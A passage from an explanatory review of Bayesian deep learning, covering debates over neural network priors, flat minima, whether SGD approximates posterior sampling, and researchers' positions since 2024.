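Only the prior can distinguish between two functions that fit the data $D$ equally well but differ on new inputs. If the prior gives such pairs of functions similar probability, Bayes' rule cannot reduce the uncertainty about new inputs, however large $D$ is. Gelada and Buckman objected to the claim that an "uninformative" prior is a safe choice when nobody knows the right one, not to Bayesian reasoning in general.

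Gelada and Buckman suspected that the usual Gaussian prior has this defect, because it gives similar density to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are right or wrong. If so, Bayesian networks give reasonable predictions only because their approximations miss the true posterior. They labelled this part speculation. They added that ensembles consistently did better than Bayesian networks, and that supporters of Bayesian networks should have to show that their priors are good.

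The speculation rests on confusing density with probability, as does the use of the MAP method in MacKay's widget example. Two weight settings can have the same density even when the function given by one occupies a vastly larger region of weight space than the function given by the other.

Two experiments also give direct evidence that the architecture shapes the prior. Wilson and Izmailov drew random weights for a small convolutional network and found that its outputs were more strongly correlated for two pictures of the same digit than for pictures of different digits. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which passing CIFAR-10 pictures through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 54% to 71%.

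Wilson's *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), a note that grew out of his reply to "recent misunderstandings", argues that averaging over weights instead of optimising them distinguishes the Bayesian approach more than the prior or Bayes' rule does. This supports averaging but doesn't meet the demand for evidence about priors, because the prior determines what goes into the average.

That demand still matters for inputs unlike the training data, where weights the data don't determine keep their prior distribution. Better priors can help, but their effects depend on the architecture. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), better priors reduced the benefit of cold posteriors in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in residual networks.

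### Flat minima

At a flat minimum of the training error, large changes to the weights have little effect on the error. Many researchers have reported that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. The Bayesian account explains this by the larger Occam factor of a flatter minimum. In many dimensions, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. A region that is 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about $2.5\times10^{41}$ times the volume. Wilson and Izmailov argue that flat regions therefore dominate the Bayesian average, even if the highest peaks of the posterior generalise badly.

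Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that curvature depends on how the network is parameterised. They could make a minimum arbitrarily sharp by rescaling the weights, without changing the function. Smith and Le replied that the prior has to be rescaled too, or the model changes. If every weight is multiplied by 10, its curvature and its prior precision both fall by a factor of 100, so the Occam factor, which depends only on their ratio, stays the same.

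This works for a change of units, but not for the rescalings of ReLU networks that Pal and Rai studied, which change the Laplace approximation while the prior stays fixed. Smith and Le acknowledged in a footnote that some reparametrisations do this.

Wilson accepts that flatness is not the only influence on generalisation and that it is easy to construct flat solutions that generalise no better than sharp ones. He still thinks flatness and generalisation are connected, because flatter solutions are easier to compress. He measures flatness with $\sum_a\lambda_a/(\lambda_a+\alpha)$, which is MacKay's effective number of parameters. As a practical predictor of generalisation, though, flatness depends on the trained weights, as do the measures that Zhang and Louis found fragile.

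### Does gradient descent sample the posterior?

The Bayesian account describes functions drawn from a posterior, but people train most networks by gradient descent. If gradient descent reaches some functions more often than sampling from the posterior would, that bias might explain generalisation instead.

The noise in SGD offers one way to connect the two. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate first moves towards a minimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the distribution of the weights it visits approximates the posterior. In the one-weight model $y=wx$, suppose each step estimates the gradient of $M$ from one of the three measurements, chosen at random. A learning rate of 0.027 then spreads the weight around 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the posterior's. A rate of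 0.0027 gives a standard deviation of 0.05. The match depends on tuning, because ordinary training need not use the learning rate that reproduces the posterior.

Smith and Le proposed that the noise pushes SGD out of sharp minima towards broad ones with higher evidence. For learning rate $\epsilon$, $N$ training examples and batches of size $B$, the strength of the noise is about

$$g\approx\frac{\epsilon N}{B}.$$

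Training needs enough noise from batches to move the weights out of sharp minima, but not so much that they can't settle into deep ones. The best batch size should therefore rise in proportion to the learning rate. It did so over two orders of magnitude in a network with 800 hidden units trained on 1,000 digits. But this noise can't be essential to generalisation. Wilson cites Geiping and colleagues, who trained large residual networks without it, by gradient descent on the full data set, and got almost the same accuracy as with SGD.

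Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions instead of weights. They defined a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test examples, with two classes. For 100 test examples there would be about $10^{30}$ such functions. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, and stop each one as soon as it makes no errors on the training set.
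2. Record the test labels that each network gives, and count how often each function appears. This estimates the probability that SGD finds it.
3. Estimate the posterior probability of the same functions, meaning how often random weights would produce them if one kept only the weights that fit the training set. Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process limit for this, because drawing random weights until they fit would take far too long.
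4. Compare the two probabilities for each function.

They agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on digits, clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training set varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and functions that made few test errors had by far the highest probabilities. This counts strongly against Gelada and Buckman's suspicion that ordinary priors hardly distinguish good functions from bad ones. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main reason the networks generalise. The choice of optimiser and batch size had smaller but measurable effects.

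The comparison used the posterior of an infinitely wide network, which cannot learn features. It also compared functions only on test examples similar to the training data. On other inputs, gradient descent and the posterior can differ sharply. Ensembles of networks trained by gradient descent beat the sampled posteriors of Izmailov and colleagues on corrupted images, which could not have happened if gradient descent drew its weights from the posterior.

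A more direct test leaves out the optimiser. In his tutorial, Neal drew 10,000 random lines to separate seven points into two classes and kept the 450 that classified every point correctly. Those 450 lines are a sample from the posterior. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares SGD with the same method applied to networks, known as "guess and check", and leaves out weight decay and data augmentation so that neither affects the result. The method soon becomes impractical. Random guesses fit $n$ two-class labels with probability $1/2^n$, or about one in a billion for 30 examples. Random networks don't produce every labelling with equal probability, but their chance of fitting all the labels can also only fall as examples are added.

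Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks found by guessing weights at random and checking their fit to the training data generalised about as well as those trained by SGD. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture. The result held with a different training error, but disappeared with a model built to lack the usual preference for simple functions. Ordinary networks also have solutions with low training error that generalise poorly, but random sampling seldom finds them.

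Other experiments with random sampling gave poor generalisation. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting studies had used training sets of different sizes, and studied sizes in between. They used binary networks, whose weights take only two values. A sampling method from physics let them estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, without guessing until a network fitted. Gradient learning generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. The optimiser therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce, which is also when the prior most influences a Bayesian network.

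Theorists have begun to prove when randomly sampled networks generalise. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that such networks generalise if the labels contain no noise and some network can reproduce the true rule. Harel and colleagues extended this to noisy labels with two classes, but only for binary weights. *Deep lifts* addresses the harder case of deep networks with continuous weights and noisy labels.

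### Positions since 2024

Accepting the explanation has not led many people to adopt the methods. In *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2024), Papamarkou, Skoularidou and 23 colleagues, many of them leading researchers in the field, argue for adoption. They say Bayesian methods suit problems with little data, models that must keep learning, and decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. They list applications in healthcare, drug discovery, astrophysics, climate science and robotics.

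They also describe mainstream adoption as "sluggish", mainly because of the computation required. Even among Bayesian methods, Gaussian processes remained the preferred choice in areas such as scientific discovery, and few people had applied Bayesian methods to language models. It was still unclear whether any scalable method could beat deep ensembles. They concede that if error bars take much more computation than a single prediction, it may be wiser to spend that computation on a more accurate model.

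*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, also gives scale as the reason MacKay's methods no longer work without modification. It proposes adapting Bayesian methods to existing deep networks instead of rebuilding deep learning around handcrafted priors whose effects nobody understands.

In November 2024, about 40 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss what Bayesian methods were still useful for. In the meeting's report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues admit that Bayesian deep learning often "underdeliver[s]" in practice. They attribute this to inaccurate posteriors, inflexible priors and a lack of suitable benchmarks, and also to researchers who expected too much and overlooked simpler methods.

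The participants debated whether Bayes' theorem is "broken" for predictions with large models, but reached no consensus. Those who thought it was argued that the theorem concerns beliefs about things in the world, and that nobody has real beliefs about a network's weights. The other side blamed the approximations, and pointed to the value of Bayesian updating when fine-tuning a model on a small data set.

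Two of the speakers questioned how much of a network needs Bayesian treatment. Laurence Aitchison argued that pretraining on data that never repeats doesn't need it, because the ordinary training objective is then equivalent to Bayesian averaging. Overfitting is not a concern because every example is new to the network. This no longer holds if examples are repeated, and Aitchison saw more use for Bayesian methods in fine-tuning. Eric Nalisnick had found no benefit in making all the weights uncertain instead of a subset, and doubted that there could ever be one.

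Participants were more optimistic about learning from data that arrive over time. Many other methods can produce error bars, but Bayes' rule also provides a way to update a model without retraining it. Philipp Hennig raised a concern about teaching. Several topics that Bayesian courses used to cover have dropped out of the usual curriculum, including support vector machines and relevance vector machines, which apply MacKay's evidence framework to kernel methods. He warned that the field will eventually forget whatever teachers leave out.
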